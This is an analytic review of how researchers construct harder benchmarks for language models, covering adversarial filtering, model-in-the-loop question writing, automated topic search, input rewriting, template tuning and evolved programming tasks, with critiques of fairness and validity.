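People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a test built from one model's failures might not compare them fairly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 then-prominent language models. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so their scores are now outdated, but the study's design is still instructive.

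Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that it filtered only test items. They trained the classifiers on the training items, then used them to choose which test items to drop. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the target and evaluated all 18 on each filtered test. The copies they evaluated were trained separately from the copies that supplied the representations. The four datasets were SNLI, MNLI (which is similar but more varied), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

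Filtering lowered every model's score, and stronger targets generally left harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target, a version of DeBERTa. The weakest models, however, scored slightly higher as the target got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak target leaves the items on which those rules fail, while a strong target answers those items correctly, so filtering removes them.

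The ranking of the models changed with the target, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. This could mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation, that the rankings vary because all the models are close to guessing. On the tests filtered with the strongest targets, the 18 scores lay between about 35% and 45%, and guessing gets 33%. If the scores were evenly spaced, adjacent scores would be about 0.6 percentage points apart. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, so much of the order would be due to chance.

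This reading fits MNLI and SNLI well. It fits the two commonsense datasets less well, because most models stayed far above chance there and their order still varied with the target, although stronger models tended to rank higher. It also doesn't explain why models built from the same pretrained model as the target nearly always fell several places from their rank on the full test. None rose, whereas luck alone would have moved some of them up. Van Hemert's swap test had a similar result for travelling salesman solvers, which had the most difficulty with maps evolved against themselves.

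The filter also tended to keep items whose answers people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI, and the official answer was a label that at least three had chosen. The labellers had agreed less about the remaining items when the target was stronger, but their agreement was consistently high on the items removed in the first round. The remaining items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and having models predict the distribution of people's answers.

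Results on an AFLite-filtered test can therefore show that the selected items are harder than the original pool, and not only for the target model. They are poor evidence of how models related to the target compare with other models, and a low score may partly reflect disputed answers.

### Writing items against a live model

A filter can only select items that are already in the pool. In *model-in-the-loop* writing, people write new items while a model tries to answer them. The writers see immediately whether the model was wrong, and they have an incentive to make it fail. Items are still selected because the model fails them, but a person generates the candidates instead of a program.

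ANLI, which uses the same task as SNLI, was written this way in three rounds. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, and each new target was also trained on the items from earlier rounds. When Phang and colleagues tested their models on ANLI, about half scored at chance on the first round. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

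On the two rounds written against it, RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below the one-third that random guessing would get right. The writers had collected items on which the patterns this model had learned lead to the wrong answer, and a freshly trained copy learned the same patterns.

AdversarialQA contains reading-comprehension questions written separately against three target models, and the questions written against stronger targets were again harder for all the models. But only two of the 18 models had served as targets for either dataset, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how unfair this way of writing questions is. Both datasets show that people could find questions that many models of the time got wrong, but not how common such questions are, because the writers were looking for them.

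### Skills that drop out of the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to selecting by failure even if every selected item is sound. Filtering can remove items that test skills the task requires but the target model has already mastered. If the target handles negation well, for instance, most items about negation disappear. A new model that is bad at negation would then lose almost no points for it, so a higher score than the target's would not show that it understands the language better.

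They also argue that such a test rewards models for being different from the target, whether or not they are better. Suppose the target answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the 100 it fails become the test. A second model answers only 800 of the original questions correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to the target's. Although it is the worse model overall, it should get about 80 of the 100 selected questions right, while the target gets none. A developer could even seek this advantage deliberately by avoiding the target's training data.

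The case for selection is that comparing strong models on easy items takes a great many items. An improvement from 80% to 81% and one from 98% to 98.1% both remove one error in twenty, but Bowman and Dahl note that the second takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. They accept that benchmarks must become much harder, much larger or both, but want to achieve this through better data collection. They do see a place for occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Each system faces its own search, which removes the unfairness of testing every system on one system's mistakes.

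### Grammar items that trick a panel

*M-GATE*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows how large the effect of selection can be with recent models (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages. Half of the sentences contained a grammatical error, and models had to say whether each sentence had one. In one Finnish example, the word for "to Thailand" has the wrong case ending, *Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*.

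As they wrote, the linguists tested each sentence on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified if at least two of them failed it. Burkert and colleagues kept the strongest models off this panel and required two failures so that the items would not depend on one model's quirks. The linguists were paid only for sentences that qualified, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists therefore checked each sentence without knowing which models had failed it, and rejected about 17%. The final test contains 100 sentences per language, mostly those that the most models had failed.

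The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the best score among 53 models, at only 0.36. The median was −0.02.

Burkert and colleagues then gave five model configurations 541 sentences that the linguists had validated but that had not made it into the test.

| Model | 541 unselected sentences | Selected sentences |
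|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

GPT-5.4 does worse than guessing on the selected sentences but detects errors fairly well on the others. Selection also changes the differences between models: Claude Fable 5 is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the selected sentences and level with it on the rest.

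The scores on the unselected sentences are not a neutral estimate of grammatical ability either. Burkert and colleagues describe these 541 sentences as free of adversarial selection, but they included only sentences that at most one panel model got wrong, which makes the set easier than the full pool. However, linguists wrote the sentences to fool models, so everyday errors might be easier still. The true score on ordinary text is unknown, and both columns depend on the cutoff the designers chose.

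An appendix shows how strongly the result depends on that threshold. It groups the sentences by how many panel models they had tricked and gives, for each group, the share of validated candidates that entered the test and the scores on those that did.

| Panel models tricked | Share selected | Median model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | – | – | – |
| One | 33% | – | – | – |
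| Two | 62% | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Three | 81% | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Four or five | 95% | −0.35 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The first two rows conflict with the rule that a sentence must trick at least two models, and the appendix does not explain the exceptions. The harder groups also have a higher proportion of sentences with errors, which models tend to accept, so the exact scores are less informative than the trend.

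The trend is strong evidence that difficulty transfers between models. Claude Fable 5's score drops from 0.53 to about zero as the number of tricked panel models rises, even though no Anthropic model was on the panel. Qwen3 235B has the lowest score, −0.34, and neither it nor any related model was on the panel. Models from different companies evidently share many weaknesses.

Some of the difficulty is still specific to the model families on the panel. For each company with a model on the panel, Burkert and colleagues rescored all the models on the sentences that at least two of the other four panel models got wrong. Compared with the rest of the field, Meta's models gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. The two rescored xAI models had not been on the panel, so their disadvantage came from a related model that was. Google's models gained only 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01.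 A mixed panel therefore reduces the problem that Phang and colleagues found, but does not remove it.

M-GATE supports the claim that each of these languages has sentences whose grammar most models misjudge. Burkert and colleagues say that the scores do not estimate performance on ordinary text, but they also contrast these scores with the models' good translation scores and conclude that models are more fluent than proficient. Much of that contrast could come from how the test sentences were selected. The translation test used the harder half of 100 sentences, while M-GATE kept sentences that several models had already got wrong, which seems a much stricter filter.

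### Selecting by stated qualities

A program can also choose demanding items without checking whether any model fails them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, BenchBuilder. It started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics.

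GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. BenchBuilder dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500-prompt benchmark is called Arena-Hard-Auto. The prompts have no answer key, so a judge model compares each answer with one from an older model, GPT-4-0314, and then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers reversed.

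After building Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues measured its *separability*, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 (87.4%), while MT-Bench, an older hand-made benchmark, separated 43 (22.6%). The comparison overstates the benefit of selecting prompts, because Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has only 160, and more prompts produce narrower intervals.

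A second experiment holds the number of prompts equal. Li and colleagues compared 250 prompts that BenchBuilder chose from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with 250 chosen at random from the same collection. The chosen prompts separated 86.7% of the pairs and the random ones 75.6%, a much smaller advantage. The gain in agreement with people was larger, as the rank correlation with the order of models in Chatbot Arena's human votes was 0.915 for the chosen prompts and 0.455 for the random ones. A test can separate models with high statistical confidence and still put them in the wrong order, so both checks are necessary.

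The judge adds its own biases. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to write more detailed answers, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. A statistical correction for length and formatting removed this advantage. GPT-4-Turbo, the default judge, also ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias.

A high score on Arena-Hard-Auto therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4-0314 on specific and mostly technical requests. The selection method doesn't put any family of models at a disadvantage, because it didn't use any model's failures to choose prompts. But the seven qualities indicate difficulty only indirectly. A prompt can have all seven and still be easy for a newer model, so a benchmark built this way can saturate like any other.

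## Searching for hard questions and rewriting existing ones

Picking out the questions in a pool that models get wrong can only find questions that somebody has already written. Programs can also create new questions by searching for topics on which models do badly, rewriting existing questions without changing the answers, or adjusting the settings of a template that generates questions.

### Searching for hard topics

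AutoBencher, by Li and colleagues (a different team from BenchBuilder's), searches for topics rather than single questions. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five short topic descriptions, such as "important events in WWII", and writes 50 questions for each. A cheaper model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers them. GPT-4 Turbo then receives all earlier descriptions and the accuracy on each, and proposes new ones meant to lower accuracy. After eight rounds, the program picks the best topic and writes a larger set of questions on it. A run costs about $15.

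The final choice depends on how 17 models do on each topic. If v is the list of their accuracies, then

Difficulty = 1 − max(v)

Separability = mean of |v − mean(v)|

Novelty = 1 − r(v, v̂).

Here v̂ is the list of accuracies that a linear regression predicts from the same models' results on existing benchmarks, and r is the rank correlation between the two lists. The program picks the topic with the highest value of

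Novelty + Difficulty + 10 × Separability,

where the factor of 10 puts the three terms on similar scales. A topic must also have *salience*, meaning practical importance. For questions of knowledge, this requires a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40%. Difficulty is 0.4 and separability is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067. If the regression predicted the top two in the opposite order, the rank correlation is 0.5 and so is novelty. The topic's total is 0.5 + 0.4 + (10 × 0.067) = 1.57. If all three models scored zero, difficulty would be 1, but separability would be zero and there would be no order to compare. Novelty is the riskiest term to maximise, because chance can also put models in a surprising order.

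Much of the difficulty comes from Wikipedia articles that only GPT-4 Turbo has access to. When Li and colleagues removed these articles for economics questions, difficulty fell from 0.32 to zero, and the median model answered 95% of the questions correctly. For other languages, GPT-4 Turbo writes the questions in English and a translation system translates them.

### What AutoBencher found

The table gives the difficulty of four sets of questions in each subject. For the last column, crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia wrote questions on the topics AutoBencher chose.

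| Subject | MMLU | AutoBencher without feedback | AutoBencher | Crowdworkers on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Economics | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Science | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Feedback from earlier rounds made the questions harder in all three subjects. Averaged over the subjects, AutoBencher scored 0.23 higher than MMLU on difficulty and 0.27 higher on novelty. Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every domain, but their results include exceptions, such as the multilingual test, where AutoBencher scored only 0.11 on difficulty, compared with 0.61 for an existing benchmark.

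The crowdworkers' questions were much easier than AutoBencher's, so a large part of the difficulty came from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions rather than from the topics. The choice of model also mattered, since difficulty in economics rose to 0.59 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions.

One headline result is that Google's Gemini Pro, then a strong model, had unexpected gaps on Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production) and the Permian extinction. It ranked 6th of the 17 models on existing economics tests but 15th on AutoBencher's Fordism questions. The 15th place is uncertain, because the published accuracies all fit a test of 42 questions, on which three more correct answers would have tied Gemini Pro for 9th. However, it also came 15th on the crowdworkers' Fordism questions, which is good evidence of a real gap. The evidence for a Permian gap is weaker, because Gemini Pro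 came 14th on AutoBencher's questions but 5th on the crowdworkers'.

Human reviewers found that the answer key was wrong for about 5% of AutoBencher's questions, ranging from 3% in mathematics to 7% in history. This is near the top of the range for benchmarks written by people, but models are especially likely to be marked wrong on such questions. Crowdworkers rated the importance of the economics questions from 0 to 4. AutoBencher's questions averaged 2.11 and MMLU's 1.87, although they gave the lowest rating to 10% of AutoBencher's questions and only 2% of MMLU's. A popular topic can still produce obscure questions. One about the Permian extinction asks how far a ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter fell below normal.

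### Rewriting the input and keeping the answer

HARDEN, which Kumaran and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from a question that already has an accepted answer and changes only the input. If x is the original input, y its answer and x′ a rewritten input, the search tries to minimise the average score

s(x′) = (1/T) Σ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

subject to C(x, x′) = 1, R(x′) = 1, V(x′) = 1 and s(x′) > 0.

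Here ŷₜ is the target's answer on attempt t, and T is 10. The first three conditions are the validity checks:

- **Correctness (C).** Claude Opus 4.8 lists the facts on which the answer depends, along with exactly what the question asks for. It then looks for each of them in the rewritten input.
- **Realism (R).** A model with web access studies similar documents and writes a scoring guide. For company accounts, the guide covers features such as the density of numbers in a table, and a variant must score at least 4 out of 5 on each.
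- **Validity (V).** Ordinary code confirms that the rewrite changed only the permitted files and still runs in the benchmark.

The last condition, s(x′) > 0, excludes variants that the target never solves.

HARDEN calls its ways of making an input harder *complexity axes*. The ten axes for company accounts include abbreviating the labels in a table, adding similar rows, adding irrelevant figures and moving a fact into a footnote. The program ranks the axes by

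4 × (share of uses that lowered the score) + (share of uses that passed the checks).

An axis that passed the checks in three of four uses and lowered the score in two of them gets 4 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.75. An unused axis gets 1.5. The program also adds points to axes that looked promising at first and subtracts them from axes that repeatedly fail. With up to 44 variants of each original question and ten attempts at each variant, the target may have to give 440 answers per original question. If two variants have the same score, the search ranks the one with the higher semantic entropy first.

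In one of the contracts, an easily checked change had a large effect. The task is to decide whether a confidentiality agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy information when the agreement ends. The agreement does not mention this, so the correct label is "not mentioned". HARDEN added "whereas" clauses at the beginning and some addresses at the end, but left the operative clauses alone. The average score of the largest target fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

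*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines a faithful rewrite more strictly, requiring the old and new questions to imply each other and forbidding irrelevant additions. The longer contract would probably fail that test. HARDEN's looser rule allows the irrelevant details found in real documents, but it also gives the search more ways to damage an item without anyone noticing.

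### Harder, or missing evidence

It can be difficult to tell a valid rewrite from a damaged one, as this invented question shows. A company sells only products and services, and the question asks by what percentage its revenue grew from 2023 to 2024, which is 8%. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the scores are also invented.

| Version | What the report contains | Does it support 8%? | Target's score |
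|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Revenue of 500 in 2023 and 540 in 2024 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Valid rewrite | Revenue of 540 in 2024; for 2023, product revenue of 320 in the table and service revenue of 180 in a footnote | Yes | 0.3 |
| Invalid rewrite | The same, but the footnote puts service revenue "between 175 and 185" | No | 0.3 |

In the valid rewrite, the target has to find the footnote and add 180 to 320. If it treats 320 as the total 2023 revenue, it will report growth of 69%, a real error that an analyst would want to know about.

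In the invalid rewrite, revenue in 2023 could be anything from 495 to 505, so growth could range from 6.9% to 9.1%. The stored answer is still 8%, so a target that assumes the midpoint will sometimes be marked right, while one that correctly replies that the report doesn't give enough information will be marked wrong. Both rewrites score 0.3, so the score and the rule against zeros can't separate them, and only the correctness check can.

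### Results on three benchmarks

Kumaran and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks and ran separate searches against three sizes of Qwen3.5. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each question once under the same checks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sizes.

| Benchmark | Original | Rewritten once | HARDEN | Questions made harder by HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
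| FinQA (company accounts) | 72.6% | 71.2% | 56.5% | 48% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical abstracts) | 76.9% | 80.8% | 40.6% | 64% |
| ContractNLI (contracts) | 71.6% | 71.3% | 56.0% | 47% |

Single rewrites made only about 13% of the questions harder, compared with 52.4% overall for HARDEN. They mostly lengthened or paraphrased the text and left the decisive evidence easy to see. On PubMedQA, they made the questions easier on average. For example, one rewrite spelled out the phrase "15 degrees head-down tilt", which may have helped the target.

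The average fall in accuracy was about the same for the largest target as for the smallest, at 21 percentage points. But larger models were more resistant on two of the three benchmarks. The number of questions that HARDEN made harder fell from 126 for the smallest target to 61 for the largest on FinQA, and from 95 to 62 on ContractNLI. It hardly changed on PubMedQA.

The effect is largest on PubMedQA, and also most worrying. On the questions that HARDEN made harder, the two larger targets' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 30%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe). Some rewritten abstracts may contain real evidence that the models misread, but others may no longer support any answer. The rule against zeros gives little protection here, because a target guessing at random on a damaged abstract would fail all ten attempts with a probability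 of only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues also do not report retesting the winning variants, so some of the drop may be due to chance in the ten attempts used to select them. They switched off the models' separate reasoning mode, though two of the three prompts still invited step-by-step work. Reasoning gave no consistent benefit in a trial, but the trial covered only 15 original questions per benchmark and no rewritten ones. They also did not measure whether the new questions are hard for other model families.

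### How well HARDEN's checks work

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the variants and judged their correctness and realism, so it could overlook the same mistake when writing and when judging. This makes human judgements especially important, but they are inconclusive.

For the correctness study, Kumaran and colleagues recruited people with jobs in finance or healthcare. Three of them reviewed each pair of original and rewritten questions, with the changes highlighted. The reviewers accepted 39 of the 40 rewrites by majority vote, including 19 of the 20 that the automatic check had rejected.

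This does not prove that 97.5% of HARDEN's rewrites are valid, because half of the sampled rewrites were ones the search would have discarded. If the check was right to reject those, the reviewers missed nearly every error, and their approval of the other half is weak evidence that those rewrites are valid. If the reviewers were right, the check throws away many good variants, which wastes effort but does not make the final test less valid.

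The check made three mistakes on the separate set of 21 FinQA pairs that the researchers labelled themselves. It rejected all ten pairs in which a model had introduced an error on request. But it agreed with the researchers on only five of the eight pairs that a person had altered to try to make them incorrect. It wrongly rejected one and wrongly accepted two, in which a location no longer matched or a figure had moved to a different time period. All three votes agreed in each of these cases, so extra votes from the same model would probably not have helped. A search is also most likely to exploit subtle errors like these, because obvious ones get filtered out. There was no such labelled set for PubMedQA, where accuracy fell the most.

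The realism check does not reliably match human judgment. On FinQA, it accepted 90% of the genuine questions and none of those written by the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo, while human majorities accepted 60% of each. The check matched the human majority on only 51.7% of the questions. On PubMedQA it matched on 85%, but mainly because both the check and the human majority accepted almost everything.

Stricter instructions might make human review more informative. Reviewers for *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compared 480 rewritten computing problems with the originals. They had to reject a rewrite if it changed a numeric limit or a tie-breaking rule, or if they were unsure. By majority vote, they still accepted 460, and the other 20 were dropped from the benchmark. This acceptance rate is similar to that in HARDEN's study but more convincing, because doubtful cases counted against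 the rewrite.

### Tuning a template to a chosen difficulty

A program that generates questions from a template can also calculate the answers, which removes much of the risk in rewriting. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a system that adjusts the settings of such a template until a target model reaches a chosen accuracy.

One of their templates describes particles on a square board. The particles and the board move and turn, and the target has to work out where everything ends up. The settings include the width of the board, from 5 to 100 squares, and the number of each kind of move, from 0 to 15. A "designer" model proposes settings, a program generates questions and answers from them, and the target attempts the questions. The designer then sees the result and proposes new settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings with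 the smallest gap

g = |observed accuracy − chosen accuracy|.

If the chosen accuracy is 50% and the target gets 80%, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the designer might add more moves. If the target then gets 45%, the gap shrinks to 5 points. Designers usually started with high settings and reduced them. To make questions easier, they often removed the board's moves first, since moving the board also moves every particle on it.

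Dsouza and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the target and chose accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Besides the board, they tested a puzzle that requires finding a sequence of arithmetic operations and a simulated airline booking service. The table gives the average gap in percentage points on newly generated questions. The random search either tried new settings or varied earlier ones that had worked well.

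| Method | Arithmetic | Board | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

BeTaL came closer to the chosen level in every case, and its gaps from that level were 1.1 to 2.8 times smaller than those of random search. The margins of error are wide because each setting was run only three times. The improvement of 2 to 4 times that Dsouza and colleagues report in their summary also draws on comparisons with weaker methods.

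The new questions also showed that the search had been partly lucky. With GPT-5 as the designer, the average gap in the airline task was 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 afterwards. Each round of that search used only 30 tasks, and each round of the arithmetic search used only ten. If a target's true accuracy is 25%, its measured accuracy on ten questions has a standard error of about 14 points, so a good match can easily be a coincidence.

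The main limitation is that someone has to build a template that generates tasks with answers a program can check, and the search can vary only the features its designer included. When Claude Opus 4.1 chose which features of the airline task to vary, BeTaL still matched the target difficulty closely for medium and hard tasks, but it missed the targets for easier levels by as much as 24 points.

### Aiming for a level or for the maximum

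Other searches maximize difficulty. *Project Auto-World* (2026) uses FunSearch to evolve programs that generate puzzles about relationships, and keeps the programs whose puzzles are hardest for a given model. Maximizing difficulty suits a search for a counterexample or a model's limits, where one extreme case may be enough. It requires very reliable validity checks, because an unsolvable question gets the highest possible difficulty. BeTaL's instructions for the arithmetic task define the top of the difficulty scale as "unsolvable".

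A medium difficulty level is usually better for comparing models. In the item response formula, the success rate P rises with ability at a rate of a × P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination. This rate is 0.25a when P is 50% but 0.0475a when P is 5%, so the same small gain in ability raises the expected score only about a fifth as much on the harder item. A test of medium difficulty also leaves room for weaker models to score lower and stronger models to score higher.

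Neither approach guarantees that harder questions test the same ability. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) evolved harder versions of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of problems that tested whether a model could interpret a specification fell from 83% to 30%, while the new problems relied more on exhaustive search and long, exact procedures. BeTaL's board questions raise a similar concern, because adding moves creates more chances for a slip without necessarily requiring deeper reasoning.

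If o4-mini gets about 25% on a BeTaL test, that is because the designer chose that level, so we learn nothing new about o4-mini from the score. We learn more from the settings needed to reach that level and from other models' scores on the same questions. Dsouza and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar results to o4-mini on the airline tasks, but their accuracy was further from the chosen levels on the other two tasks. On all three, the tests designed to be harder for o4-mini were generally harder for the other two models. Dsouza and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the tests measure fundamental abilities, but larger boards and longer sequences would make almost any model fail more often.

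## Generating harder programming and agent tasks

Programming tasks suit automated search because a computer can check solutions by running them. Once a search has a program that solves a task, it can run that program on new inputs to get the correct outputs. It can then score the target's program by comparing its outputs on the same inputs with the correct ones, without a judge model. Tasks for *agents*, models that act through tools such as a booking system or a desktop application, can be scored similarly. When the agent stops, a program called a *checker* compares the final state of the system with the state the task required.

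Running code does not establish that the written task describes what the reference program does, or that a checker accepts correct solutions its author did not think of.

### Changing the solution first

*BenchEvolver* (June 2026) handles the first problem by starting from the solution instead of the question. It has five steps:

1. **Change the solution.** A model rewrites the reference program so that it solves a harder problem with a different algorithm, and explains why the old program would now fail.
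2. **Derive the task.** The model writes a problem statement from the new program and generates test inputs of several sizes. Running the program supplies the outputs.
3. **Compare independent solutions.** From the statement alone, a model writes a slow brute-force program and separately predicts the outputs of the public examples. If these disagree with the reference program, the system tries to repair the faulty part, up to three times.
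4. **Measure the pass rate.** Each target model makes four attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every hidden test. The candidate must be harder than its seed, and a judge model rejects near-duplicates and tasks that are hard only because of odd wording or formats.
5. **Store the result in memory.** The system records which changes worked, which failed and what errors the targets made. It also keeps a list of ideas that succeeded on other seeds, and a candidate that reuses one needs a larger gain in difficulty.

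An accepted task becomes the parent of the next one. In one example, the seed task gives a list of numbers and asks how many other lists have the same differences between neighbours while keeping each entry within given limits. Every such list is the original plus a constant. Each entry's limits allow a single unbroken range of constants, so the program only has to find where these ranges overlap. The evolved task replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The allowed values can then have gaps. For example, if x XOR 2 must lie between 1 and 2, x can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. Intersecting single ranges no longer works, so the program has to build the answer bit by bit.

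The comparison in step 3 is weakest on large inputs, because brute force is too slow there and the correctness of the outputs depends on the reference program alone. Brute force is rarely possible in scientific programming, so a model instead tries to solve the task from the statement. The best of three attempts has to pass at least half the tests, so a statement could pass this check and still omit something that the other tests depend on.

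*AutoCodeBench*, which covers 20 programming languages, also derives its problems from solutions and gets its test outputs by running code.

### Ablations and the expert study

The main comparison used 65 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. GPT-5.4-mini evolved the problems, and the targets were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. One simplified version of the method wrote the problem statement first, and another had no memory.

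| Version | Seeds with at least one accepted harder task | Accepted tasks judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Full system | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |

Memory accounts for about half of the improvement in both columns. However, another language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding tool Claude Code, judged validity, and it may have missed errors that language models tend to overlook. The full system's validity rate also depended on which model evolved the tasks. It was 89.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On scientific tasks, it ranged from 88.9% to 98.2%.

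Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 100 groups of problems, each containing a seed and its descendants, without knowing which was which. They rated the evolved problems harder (3.21 against 1.83 on a five-point scale) and slightly clearer (4.83 against 4.45). The median estimated rating on Codeforces, a competition site, rose from 1125 to 2100, roughly from beginner to strong amateur. To check whether the tasks were varied, the experts also listed the algorithms each problem required. The number of categories grew from 19 among the seeds to 30 among the evolved problems, and 95.6% of the groups gained at least one category.

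Some of that growth is expected, because the experts saw 207 evolved problems but only 72 different seeds, and a larger set tends to contain more categories. Set size is a less likely explanation for the rise in ratings. That rise and the clarity scores together suggest that the difficulty seldom comes from confusing problem statements.

### Uneven drops

The researchers then evolved saturated medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems and tested eight models on the evolved versions. On the hard problems, the average pass rate fell from 87.0% on the seeds to 45.7% on the evolved versions. The last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus, a 91-problem benchmark that the researchers assembled from the medium and hard problems.

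| Model | Hard seeds | Evolved from hard seeds | Drop (points) | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 | 29.6% |
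| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 | 47.5% |

The search for hard problems targeted GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scores drop by an average of 42.4 points, compared with 40.9 for the other six models. The tasks are therefore also hard for models that weren't used to guide the search, although four of those six are related to the targets.

The two unrelated models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Qwen-3.7-Max came last on the seeds and second on the evolved tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost almost three quarters of its score. With 55 evolved tasks, the standard error of each score is about 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Part of it comes from the choice of seeds, which were problems that the two targets already solved. This guaranteed high starting scores for the targets but not for Qwen. Qwen also isn't resistant to evolved tasks in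 general, since it lost 30.7 points on the medium problems, more than the average of 26.8.

DeepSeek had the largest drop on both sets, which suggests a weakness on longer or more advanced problems. But it ran in a high-effort thinking mode, and every call had a 600-second limit, so it might have lost points by running out of time on problems it could otherwise solve.

LiveCodeBench-Plus, which contains 64 evolved tasks and 27 original ones, raises a separate problem. Human reviewers checked every evolved task, and the researchers then kept only those with an average pass rate between 5% and 75% across the eight models that the benchmark ranks. The original tasks had to meet the same upper limit. The average score therefore can't exceed 75%, and the actual average of 46% is weak evidence about how hard programming is for these models.

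The filter can also affect the ranking. If seven models always solve a task and only Qwen fails, the average is 87.5% and the task is dropped. If the three GPT models fail and the other five succeed, the average is 62.5% and the task stays. Tasks that expose a weakness shared by several models from one company are therefore more likely to stay than tasks that expose a weakness in another company's only model. This favours Qwen and DeepSeek, so it can't explain DeepSeek's low score. Testing new models on the finished benchmark would avoid ranking the same models that shaped it, but the tasks would still be ones that the original eight found difficult.

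### Training on the evolved tasks

If evolved tasks are hard because they demand more programming skill, training on them should help a model solve problems written by people. The researchers tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, which both evolved the tasks and learned from them. They started with 880 older LiveCodeBench problems and evolved those the model solved in all five attempts, producing 586 new tasks from 404 seeds. The model then trained by reinforcement learning, making 16 attempts per problem and receiving a reward for each correct program.

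The table gives pass rates on problems the model did not train on. People wrote the first two sets, and Gemini 3 Flash evolved the third.

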